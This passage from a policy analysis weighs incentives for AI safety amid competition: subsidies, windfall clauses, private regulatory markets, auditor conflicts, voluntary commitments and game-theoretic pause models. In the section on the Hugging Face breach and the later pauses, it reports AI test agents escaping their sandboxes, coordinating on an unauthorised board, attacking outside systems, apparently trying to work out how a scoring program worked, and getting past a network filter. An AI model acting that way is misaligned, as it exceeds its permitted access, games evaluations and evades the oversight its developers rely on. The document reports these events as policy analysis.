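Jensen and colleagues also considered subsidising only one developer. A small subsidy often reduced safety, since the developer spent much of it on performance. A very large one could make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, because the other developers could no longer compete and the favoured one could concentrate on safety. This would in effect create a monopoly. The result also assumes that the winner gains nothing extra from better performance once its rivals can no longer compete.

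Subsidising the most careful developer isn't reliable either. If only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, it helps to subsidise a developer that thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does. If their views differ only a little, the same subsidy can make matters worse. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, but did not prove that they hold in general.

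A subsidy restricted to safety research should do better, but competition could still cancel part of the gain. In Gan's race model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The labs also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves no computing power for serving customers. The model probably overstates this increase because it ignores revenue from customers during the race.

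Gan's paper on computing power models one regulated lab. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety early in the takeoff period lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and customers lose about two months' worth of services. A subsidy might have to cover a loss of that size, but this rough estimate depends on the same assumed risks as the race model.

### Public contracts and prizes

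A government can refuse to buy AI from developers that fail an independent safety test. In the release decision, a contract worth more than $20 million in profit would make vetting customers more profitable than shipping the model unchanged. The developer would win a sale that rivals who failed the test couldn't get. But a company that expects to win a market worth hundreds of billions may not care much about one public contract.

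The United States already attaches conditions to government purchases of AI, though not always for safety. A July 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The government could also require protection against theft or misuse as a condition of purchase.

A prize pays for a result, so its sponsor doesn't have to know who will achieve it or how. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA gave $4 million to the winner of its contest to build AI that finds and repairs software flaws. Prizes work best when judges can test the result, for instance by asking experts to break a safeguard. It is much harder to test whether a system will remain under human control for years.

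If the sponsor makes the winner publish its solution, careless developers get it too, and safety becomes easier for everyone to achieve. Developers may respond by moving faster. In Gan's race model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same pace. Because labs in the model speed up, the chance falls only to 66%.

### Shrinking the prize for winning

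In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any extreme profits. A company might agree to this while it still thinks such profits unlikely. The main aim was to share the benefits of AI widely, but the promise could also make winning the AI race less valuable.

That would require the share to rise steeply with profits. In Gan's race model, no lab would slow down if all gave up the same share of their earnings, because all the payoffs would shrink in proportion. Taking two-thirds of the winner's prize, and nothing else, would reduce capability research from 50% to 8% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

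A promise mild enough for companies to sign would probably take much less. Suppose a clause took nothing from profits below 0.1% of the world's annual output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, and 20% of profits above that. If world output were $120 trillion, a company with $1 trillion in annual profit would give away about $9 billion, less than 1% of its profit. That money could do a lot of good but would hardly weaken the incentive to win.

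A company that signed a steeper clause might have trouble raising money, because investors could back a rival that hadn't signed. OpenAI's history suggests this is a real problem. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

A tax would avoid that disadvantage among the companies it covered. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes one for a future in which a few "superstar firms" dominate each industry. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, would have generative AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares, so that the public owned part of them. Public ownership would spread the profits, but it would probably not slow the race, because the other shareholders would give up the same proportion of their company whether it won the race or lost.

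A government could instead tax speed directly. In Gan's baseline, finishing a month sooner raises a racing lab's expected payoff by about 2.75%, before counting the added danger. A tax would have to cancel nearly all of that gain to slow the labs to the pace of the common rule. For a lab that expected to be worth $1 trillion at the end, the tax would be about $27 billion for every month saved.

Some developers want to lead because they don't trust their rivals with such powerful technology, and a profits tax leaves that motive in place. Sharing the winner's profits could weaken it a little by making a rival's success less bad for everyone else. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams took more care when they minded a rival's success less.

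### Which incentives exist in practice

Frontier developers already face some liability and can buy some insurance, and governments use contracts and prizes on a small scale. The American research tax credit rewards safety research and capability research alike. Measures meant to reduce the reward for speed are still only proposals.

| Instrument | When the developer feels it | Does it narrow the gap between careful and careless rivals? | Status in December 2026 |
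|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | After harm, or earlier if the developer plans for it | Yes, if victims can sue both and both can pay | In force, with many open questions about AI |
| Insurance | At purchase and renewal | Only if both need cover | Available, but not for the largest losses |
| Tax on risk or computing power | Before harm | Yes, among the companies it covers | Proposal |
| Tax credit for safety | When the company pays its taxes | Partly; it lowers the cost of safety but not the reward for speed | Proposal |
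| Subsidised computing power for safety | Before or during development | Partly; labs may respond by racing faster | Proposal for frontier developers |
| Public contracts | Before a sale | Yes, among companies that want the contract | In use, but not always for safety |
| Prizes | After a success | Yes, if the winner has to share its solution | Small contests |
| Windfall Clause | After extreme profits | A promise favours rivals that don't sign | Proposal |
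| Steep tax on extreme profits | After extreme profits | Yes, among the companies it covers | Proposal |

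## The case for public goals and private verifiers

A tax on risk, an insurance policy and a public contract with safety conditions all require someone outside the company who can judge how dangerous a model is. Governments employ few such people. Supporters of a mixed arrangement want private firms to make these judgments for a fee and the government to set the goals those firms must meet.

Hadfield and Clark (2026) make this case at length in *Regulatory Markets*. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would have to buy the services they propose. He worked at OpenAI when he and Hadfield published their first version in December 2019. His ties to AI developers are a reason to examine closely the parts of the plan that suit developers, such as letting them choose who regulates them.

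Hadfield and Clark think that legislatures lack the technical skill to write detailed rules (the technical deficit) and that industry lacks the democratic mandate to do so (the democratic deficit). The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't define an acceptable level of risk or explain how to measure it. Officials hope that standards bodies will supply the details. Yet ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, mostly requires each company to adopt its own AI policy and objectives and follow them.

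The democratic deficit would remain even with better engineering. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, wrote safety standards for steam boilers, which raised no great political question because everyone wanted to prevent explosions on riverboats. People disagree much more about how many harmless questions a model should refuse in order to stop one attack. Most of the experts who write international standards work for companies that will use them, and the public usually has to pay to read the standards. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on 14 AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share the texts.

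China is a partial exception to the technical deficit. A standard from a state-authorised body requires AI services to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions they should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set they should answer. Hadfield and Clark accept that this looks like clear guidance, but say nobody knows how it will affect the quality and cost of the systems.

### How a regulatory market works

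In a regulatory market, the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators work out how to reach them. The release decision might then go like this:

1. A legislature or agency sets an outcome. It could be a number, for example that people without hacking experience who use the model must fail in at least 999 of 1,000 attempts to break into a copy of a power plant's control system. It could also be a principle, such as high confidence that the model won't help them do it.
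2. Firms that want to become private regulators apply for a licence. Each has to show that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. The law sets a date by which every developer must have a contract with a licensed regulator. The developer chooses one, pays it, and can switch to another later.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, tests the model and monitors the developer. It can also fine the developer if the government has authorised it to do so.
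5. The government checks the private regulators, for instance by attacking models they have approved.

If government testers could break into the copy using three of the four models that one regulator had approved, but none of those approved by its competitors, the licensing agency would have good reason to act. It could attach conditions to the regulator's licence, suspend it or revoke it. If the agency revoked the licence, the regulator's clients would have to hire another regulator. Hadfield and Clark stress that this threat has to be realistic, so there must be enough other regulators and switching must be fairly easy. Otherwise the agency might keep a bad regulator because its clients could not find a replacement.

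For some dangers, nobody yet knows what numerical goal to set. In Hadfield and Clark's example of biological weapons, an expert group would license companies that test models. A company would qualify if its work justifies high confidence that a model can't be tricked into helping terrorists and other non-state groups produce certain toxins. At first the experts would decide case by case what counts as high confidence. They would re-examine the companies often and make the criteria more specific as they learned.

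A market for private verifiers is supposed to attract money and talent to regulation. Hadfield and Clark cite a 2024 estimate that only 2% of AI research is about safety. A firm that found a cheaper or faster way to detect dangerous capabilities could use it to win clients. A government laboratory would have less to gain from the same discovery.

Every developer has to hire a regulator and meet the same outcome, so the arrangement works as a common rule. The careful developer would have much less need to guess how well its rival had tested its model. But it would still gain from passing sooner, so it would look for a quick regulator. A regulator may be quick because it has better tools or because it runs fewer tests.

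Hadfield and Clark also expect the government's job to become easier, since it might oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. That advantage mostly disappears in frontier AI, where there may be no more developers than regulators. As Hadfield and Clark concede, the government would still need people who could find what a private regulator had missed, so their plan reduces the technical deficit but doesn't remove it.

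### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) keeps the licensed private bodies but lets developers decide whether to join. Each body checks once a year whether its developers meet its standards, and those that do gain protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners don't have to compensate victims of phone fraud. He also doubts that judges and juries with no expertise in AI should write the first standards for it.

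The protection doesn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from a model the company itself was running. It would cover a customer using a model to attack a power plant, but not an escape like that of OpenAI's test agents.

Whether such a bargain makes AI safer depends on how the private standard compares with what a developer would do anyway to avoid being sued. In the earlier example of full liability, which used invented costs, the developer's cheapest option was to vet its customers, at an expected cost of $170 million. If it could get certified just by monitoring accounts more closely, its expected cost would fall to $55 million before the auditor's fee. It would then stop vetting, and the chance of an attack would rise from 0.2% to 0.5%. If certification required vetting, the developer would still save $100 million by getting certified, and the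 risk would stay at 0.2%.

Certification is much less attractive where lawsuits are a weak threat. If victims had a one-in-ten chance of winning, the uncertified developer's expected total cost would be $80 million, and a certificate that required vetting would save it $10 million. A young company that couldn't pay the damages anyway would gain even less, so the rival that the careful developer fears most may have the least reason to join.

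Ball suggests weaker forms of protection. The protection could apply only to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that, the developer might have no protection, or courts might presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise. With no protection above the limit, a developer would still risk having to pay for a $50 billion blackout.

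### What Illinois and California enacted

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law resembles those in California and New York but also requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It includes rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results (LegiScan, summary in *IL SB0315*, 2026).

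Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move away from relying on developers' self-reporting. But developers still write their own safety frameworks, as in California, so Illinois has private verifiers while leaving many of the goals to the companies.

California took a different approach on 9 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations". Applicants must describe their methods and show their competence. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking into account problems such as conflicts of interest or false statements in audit reports. Developers do not have to hire these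 organisations.

An earlier draft of the bill offered certified developers a legal presumption that could protect them in civil cases, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The idea is close to Ball's, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source.

The signed law doesn't keep that protection. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a court can still find an audited developer liable. Developers have no duty to hire a verifier and only a modest legal reward for doing so. Legislators also dropped a planned state commission on AI safety standards. The commission was still in the bill when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed it for a hearing on 1 July (*SB 813*, 2026).

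In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney called his bill a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. Illinois had made audits mandatory two months earlier, so the description fits California's plan for designating verifiers better than it fits auditing in general.

AB 1405 regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may check whether an AI company's internal controls comply with California law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They have to tell the company what they found, how it could fix any deficiencies, and what they couldn't examine. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish these reports. Registration is much easier to obtain than a licence, because auditors have to describe their methods but don't have to pass a test of how well those methods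 work. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer it to the Attorney General.

| | Must developers have an audit? | What does the verifier check? | What does a good result bring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's proposal | Yes | Requirements it has written to achieve the government's outcome | Compliance with the law |
| Ball's proposal | No | Standards that the private body has written | Protection from lawsuits over users' misuse |
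| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Compliance with the Act | Compliance with the law |
| California SB 813 | No | Risks, using methods it has described to the state | Evidence that a court may consider |
| California AB 1405 | No | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | No special legal benefit |

### When the audited company pays the auditor

In all these arrangements, developers can choose and pay the body that judges them, as can the companies that signed the White House Accord. SB 813 forbids designated verifiers to accept payment that depends on the result, but that doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A verifier might earn $5 million a year from a developer and hope to keep it as a client for ten years. A report that delays a valuable model could then cost the verifier $50 million in future fees, even though no payment depended on its findings.

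The hope of a job can also influence an auditor. AB 1405 bars individual auditors from seeking work with a developer while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have kept them from accepting a job there for 12 months afterwards, but the final law does not include that rule.

There is good evidence of how much this conflict can matter, though from a very different industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. The auditors must therefore have passed nearly nine in ten of the plants that broke the rule. They typically reported emissions just below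 the limit.

For two years, the researchers tested a different system on some of the plants. They assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully and gave a false pass to a much smaller share of plants. Duflo and colleagues found that the plants also reduced their pollution, which matters more than the honest reports. Because the new system combined all three changes, the experiment can't show which had the largest effect.

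A state could copy this system for AI. It could collect a fee from every developer, assign verifiers to companies by lot each year, and have its own staff repeat some of the tests. Repeating a test would be harder than in Gujarat, where an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, because two skilled teams may honestly disagree about whether a model can hack into a power plant's computers.

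Drawing lots would also conflict with the idea of a regulatory market. Hadfield and Clark rely on developers' freedom of choice to create competition, which is supposed to produce better tests. If the state assigns the clients, a verifier can't attract more of them by inventing a better method. The state would have to reward good verifiers another way, such as with higher pay or more work.

### Paying verifiers to look hard

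Paying private regulators a bounty for each developer they catch behaving unsafely can fail. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how, using a model of a regulatory market in which companies gradually adopt whatever conduct pays best. Developers learn how much effort their regulator makes, and behave safely only if it is diligent. A diligent regulator then catches nobody and earns no bounty, so it has no reason to stay diligent.

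Bova and colleagues recommend that the government pay private regulators unless it discovers unsafe conduct that the regulators should have caught. In an invented example, thorough testing costs a regulator an extra $2 million, the government's reward is $10 million, and developers cut corners only if their regulator is lax.

With a bounty, the thorough regulator loses $2 million and the lax one breaks even. With the payment that Bova and colleagues recommend, the thorough regulator makes $8 million. The lax one makes nothing if the government discovers what the regulator missed, and $10 million otherwise. Being thorough is therefore more profitable only if the government discovers more than 20% of such failures. So even with well-designed payments, the government needs something like Gujarat's repeated measurements to catch them.

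### How competition can lower standards

Licensed private regulators all have to achieve the same outcome, so in theory they compete only on cost and efficiency. But a regulator that skips tests is also cheaper and faster, and the government may not find out until there is an accident. A developer that fears falling behind has a strong reason to choose such a regulator, and its rivals then have a reason to do the same.

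Hadfield and Clark give two warnings from other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies that rated the safety of investments had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their mistakes. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the American aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own complex systems and lacked the money to supervise this work properly. In both cases, the government relied on private companies to do the checking but did not supervise them enough.

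Ball would discourage developers from choosing a lax private body by making all its clients share the penalty. If the government revoked the body's licence, every client would lose its protection from lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong, so developers would have a reason to avoid a body with careless clients. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument. It may be too blunt to use against a body that certified most of the industry, because revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once.

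Hadfield and Clark suggest limits on market share, which would make a revocation less disruptive. Competing verifiers might also report one that was cheating, since it would be taking their clients. But both remedies need a fairly large market, and Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three developers could hardly support one. With six developers and three verifiers, each verifier would have two clients on average and might lose half its income if one left. A verifier could better withstand losing a frontier developer if it also tested AI for banks, hospitals and other customers.

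### What an auditor needs to see

Even an honest verifier can miss a danger if the developer gives it too little access. An auditor mainly needs documents, test records and interviews to check whether a company followed its own safety framework. But the auditor has to test the model itself, preferably in a version without safeguards, to judge whether the model can break into a power plant's computer systems. The public version might refuse every request, so testing it alone might not show what the model could do for an attacker who got around the refusals.

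The amount of testing matters too. If a model succeeds in one of every 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts has only about a 10% chance of seeing a success. For a 95% chance, the tester needs about 3,000 attempts. An auditor who arrives two weeks before a planned release may not have the time or computing power for that many realistic attacks.

The Illinois law sets requirements for auditors' access, but the audits don't begin until 2028. AB 1405 requires auditors to disclose important gaps in what they could examine, though the developer may be the only one who reads the disclosure. Neither California law gives an auditor the right to test a model. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which could greatly improve access if they keep the pledge.

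The access auditors have now may be enough to check a company's paperwork and procedures, but not to judge dependably how dangerous a model is, because the developer can still decide what to show. The more a developer fears that bad findings will delay a model's release, the more reason it has to show very little.

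## Do voluntary commitments survive competition?

AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023, which is long enough to check whether they kept some of them. Most of the promises were easy to keep, but a few became difficult in 2026. How the companies responded to those is better evidence of whether promises hold up under close competition.

### What 16 companies could show

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) published the first full check of the 2023 White House commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored all 16 companies, the original seven and the nine that had joined by July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 supported a yes. Two researchers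 scored each company independently and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53.3%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. This gap doesn't show that the Forum improved its members' conduct, because all six were also among the first signatories and their practices may have matched the commitments better from the start.

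Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because they give Palantir zero in their text and full marks in their tables. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. Companies also averaged low scores for rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%) and for attacking their own models to find dangers (35%). Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for every danger named in the pledge.

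Some points were easy to earn. Every company described what its models can do, which also serves as advertising. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, but many earned those points because they made no images or sound that needed marking.

A zero means only that the researchers found no published evidence. Only one of the eight commitments promised public reports, and a company has good reason not to describe in detail how it protects its model weights from theft. Still, for each of the three questions about model weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so secrecy probably doesn't explain all the zeros.

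The scores can also be too high, because the researchers relied on what companies wrote about themselves. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments.

The main limitation of these scores as evidence about competition is that none of the 30 questions covered whether a company had given up a lead, so a company could have scored 100% without ever delaying a model.

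### Promises with an exit

Safety frameworks can contain promises to delay. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for the safeguards it had. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

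In the release decision, most of the loss from delay came from customers who signed with the rival. A developer with a long lead would lose few customers this way, so the revised promise applies mainly when keeping it would do the developer little commercial harm.

The argument for the change is that a lone pause protects few people if a rival releases its model anyway. But the rival can make the same argument. In a close race no developer has a significant lead, so if every framework had this clause, no one would be required to stop.

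Other frameworks have had similar escape clauses. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model had to "uniquely" enable a catastrophe to cross the most serious thresholds. If another company had already released a model that could break into power plants, it would therefore have been easier for Meta to release one too.

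These clauses do make the promises more honest. A company that would never let a rival pull far ahead shouldn't claim that it would, and rivals and legislators can plan better if they know its intentions. They also know that they can't rely on the promise in a close race.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 AI agents, model copies that can carry out tasks on their own, escaped the closed environments they were supposed to work in. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 95% of them ran an unreleased research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Hundreds of the agents then attacked Hugging Face's systems.

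METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 agents joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, more than to steal the answers.

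The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had promised to watch its models, but it didn't learn that they were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

### What caused the pauses, and did they last?

After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for two weeks on models it meant to release, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

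After its models broke into three organisations during tests, Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it reported on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI paused again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then announced that it was pausing all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

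A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

No law written for frontier AI required OpenAI or Anthropic to make these decisions. The companies gave up far more than they would have by publishing a report, so the decisions are the best evidence that a leading developer will sometimes hold back while its rivals continue.

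But every one of them followed a failure in the company's own systems. A bank or a law firm won't give an agent access to its files if the agent exceeds its instructions, and such an agent can also expose its developer to lawsuits and investigations. Caution therefore largely served the company's commercial interests, unlike in the release decision, where the model does exactly what its customers want and the people it endangers are strangers. The two leading developers were also in trouble at the same time, so each probably stood to lose less ground to the other by slowing down.

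The August pauses lasted only weeks. OpenAI set no end date for the September pause, saying it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, a condition that OpenAI itself judges. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra stopped one public release but didn't commit OpenAI to hold back the next model or stop using Astra internally.

Competition can also spread good practices. In a passage thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. This sounds plausible for practices such as publishing test results, which recruits can see and rivals can copy easily. thezvi objects that Anthropic must stay near the front to lead by example, which pushes its rivals to develop AI faster as well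 as more safely.

### A proposal to slow down together

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked the whole industry to develop new capabilities more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

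1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

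Amodei didn't expect voluntary action to be enough. He called regulation the most effective way to slow the industry because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, The American Conservative). He still wanted companies to start voluntarily because laws take time.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. The matching pledges cover inspection, but nobody has committed to a particular pace of development.

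Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect outsiders from misuse of the newest models for a while, but it would not prevent accidents inside the companies, where the Hugging Face attack began.

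The American Conservative suspects a cartel that would benefit Anthropic and other established companies at the expense of newcomers. It also questions how independent the evaluators would be. The magazine reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, and that a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic's payments to Accenture raise the same worry as in Gujarat, where polluting plants hired their own auditors. Whether the plan would stifle newcomers is harder to judge, because it depends on whether the limits would apply to companies far from the frontier.

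### Why rivals can't simply agree

Amodei's second step may be illegal in the United States without government help. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When rivals simply agree to produce less, courts usually condemn the agreement without asking whether it had benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a pact to slow AI development could look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

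A good motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe structures. The Court held that the society couldn't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was dangerous, and AI companies would have to make a similar argument.

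The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection. Courts have to weigh the benefits of a qualifying joint research venture or standards body against its harm to competition. This probably makes it safer for developers to write a common test together than to agree on a delay. Holland & Knight consider the protection only partial and suggest that companies involve the government, which could create a new exemption. Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

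Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to delay innovation, which can hurt the public when the innovation would have protected it. In 1969, American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay equipment that reduces air pollution. Some AI research also protects people, so an agreement to slow it could be harmful too. An antitrust waiver could reduce this danger by allowing limits on capability research but not on safety research, prices or sales to customers.

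A statute would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that each obey the same law don't need to make an agreement with one another. Antitrust law therefore gives companies that want a common limit on the pace of AI development a reason to favor regulation, even if they would rather set the limit themselves.

### What one careful lab achieves

Gan calculated what happens in his race model if one of three labs slows down alone. All three start by spending half their computing power on capability research, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

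| Share of computing power the careful lab spends on capability research | Rivals' response | Chance of catastrophe if it acts alone | Chance if all three follow the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

If one lab nearly stops, it achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. That is still an 18-percentage-point fall in the chance of catastrophe, which is very large and, if the model is right, undermines the excuse that pausing alone is pointless. But by Gan's formulas, that lab would reach the end of the takeoff period about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the commercial prize would fall from 33% to about 1%.

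The labs can't solve this by promising one another to go slowly, because each lab would gain by breaking the promise. At the common rule's slow pace, another month of delay reduces the risk by far less than a racing lab requires before it will wait.

Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord, which doesn't limit how fast a lab develops new capabilities. Even excellent audits would barely change how much each lab stands to gain from finishing first. Turning the four layers of controls into law wouldn't change that incentive either, unless the law also limited speed.

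Audits could still reduce risk by making labs take safety more seriously. But if audits led every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, the labs would race faster, as they did with subsidies, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 53.6%. If labs devoted the same share to safety under a common rule on capability research, the chance would be 4.1%.

Gan finds that if a common speed limit could delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months, the best such limit would lower the chance of catastrophe to 47%, with safety spending still at 5%. In his model, one extra year for everyone reduces the risk more than a fivefold increase in safety effort without a limit. His figures rest on assumed risks, and he doesn't model how well the audits would work. The comparison supports Amodei's hope for an extra year or two, but it doesn't establish how much that time would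 reduce the actual risk.

### When two rivals can hold a pause

Each lab in Gan's model chooses one pace and keeps to it, so no lab can respond when another speeds up. Real companies watch their rivals. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time and ask when the firms can keep each other to a safe pace.

In this model, safety research advances steadily, exactly as fast as a firm that paces itself but more slowly than a firm that races. There is no danger while safety research can handle the more advanced firm's AI. Beyond that point, a disaster may end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as the AI gets further ahead of safety research. A firm's progress raises its own profit and lowers its rival's.

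Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's own profit by 30% and lowers its rival's by 25%, and safety research moves at half the speed of a racing firm. Suppose also that the annual risk of disaster is the same however far the AI has gone beyond the safe level. (All of these are continuous rates.) If both firms race instead of pacing themselves, each firm's profit grows by an extra 2.5 percentage points a year. A firm whose rival is racing anyway gains 15 points by racing too. The outcome then depends on the risk:

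- **Below 2.5% a year**, a lasting mutual pause is impossible, because both firms make more money by racing together.
- **Between 2.5% and 15%**, the firms may pace themselves or race, depending on what each expects of the other.
- **Above 15%**, racing whatever happens no longer pays, even against a rival that always races.

Voluntary commitments have their best chance in the middle range. Each firm can pace itself as long as the other does, and both can threaten to race permanently if either breaks the arrangement. A public pledge could help the firms settle on that outcome, but it could do little in the lowest range, where neither firm wants the pause. The firms in the model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, so they would race at a 2% annual risk that everyone else might find intolerable.

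The threat works only if each firm finds out quickly that the other has cheated. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see the progress. A firm can race in secret for that long and gain a lead that its rival can't undo by responding later. In the example, with profits discounted at 10% a year and a 3% annual risk of disaster, a mutual pause holds only if the delay is shorter than about six months. At a 5% risk, it can hold with a delay of up to two and a half years, because a race would hurt both firms more.

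Musk's suggestion that companies keep researching but withhold the results would lengthen this delay. Embedded evaluators could shorten it, as Fudenberg and Koh point out. To do so, they would have to tell rivals or the public how capable a company's unreleased models were. Under Amodei's plan, they would only check safety practices and report incidents. Companies may be reluctant to go further, since the capabilities of an unreleased model are among their most valuable secrets.

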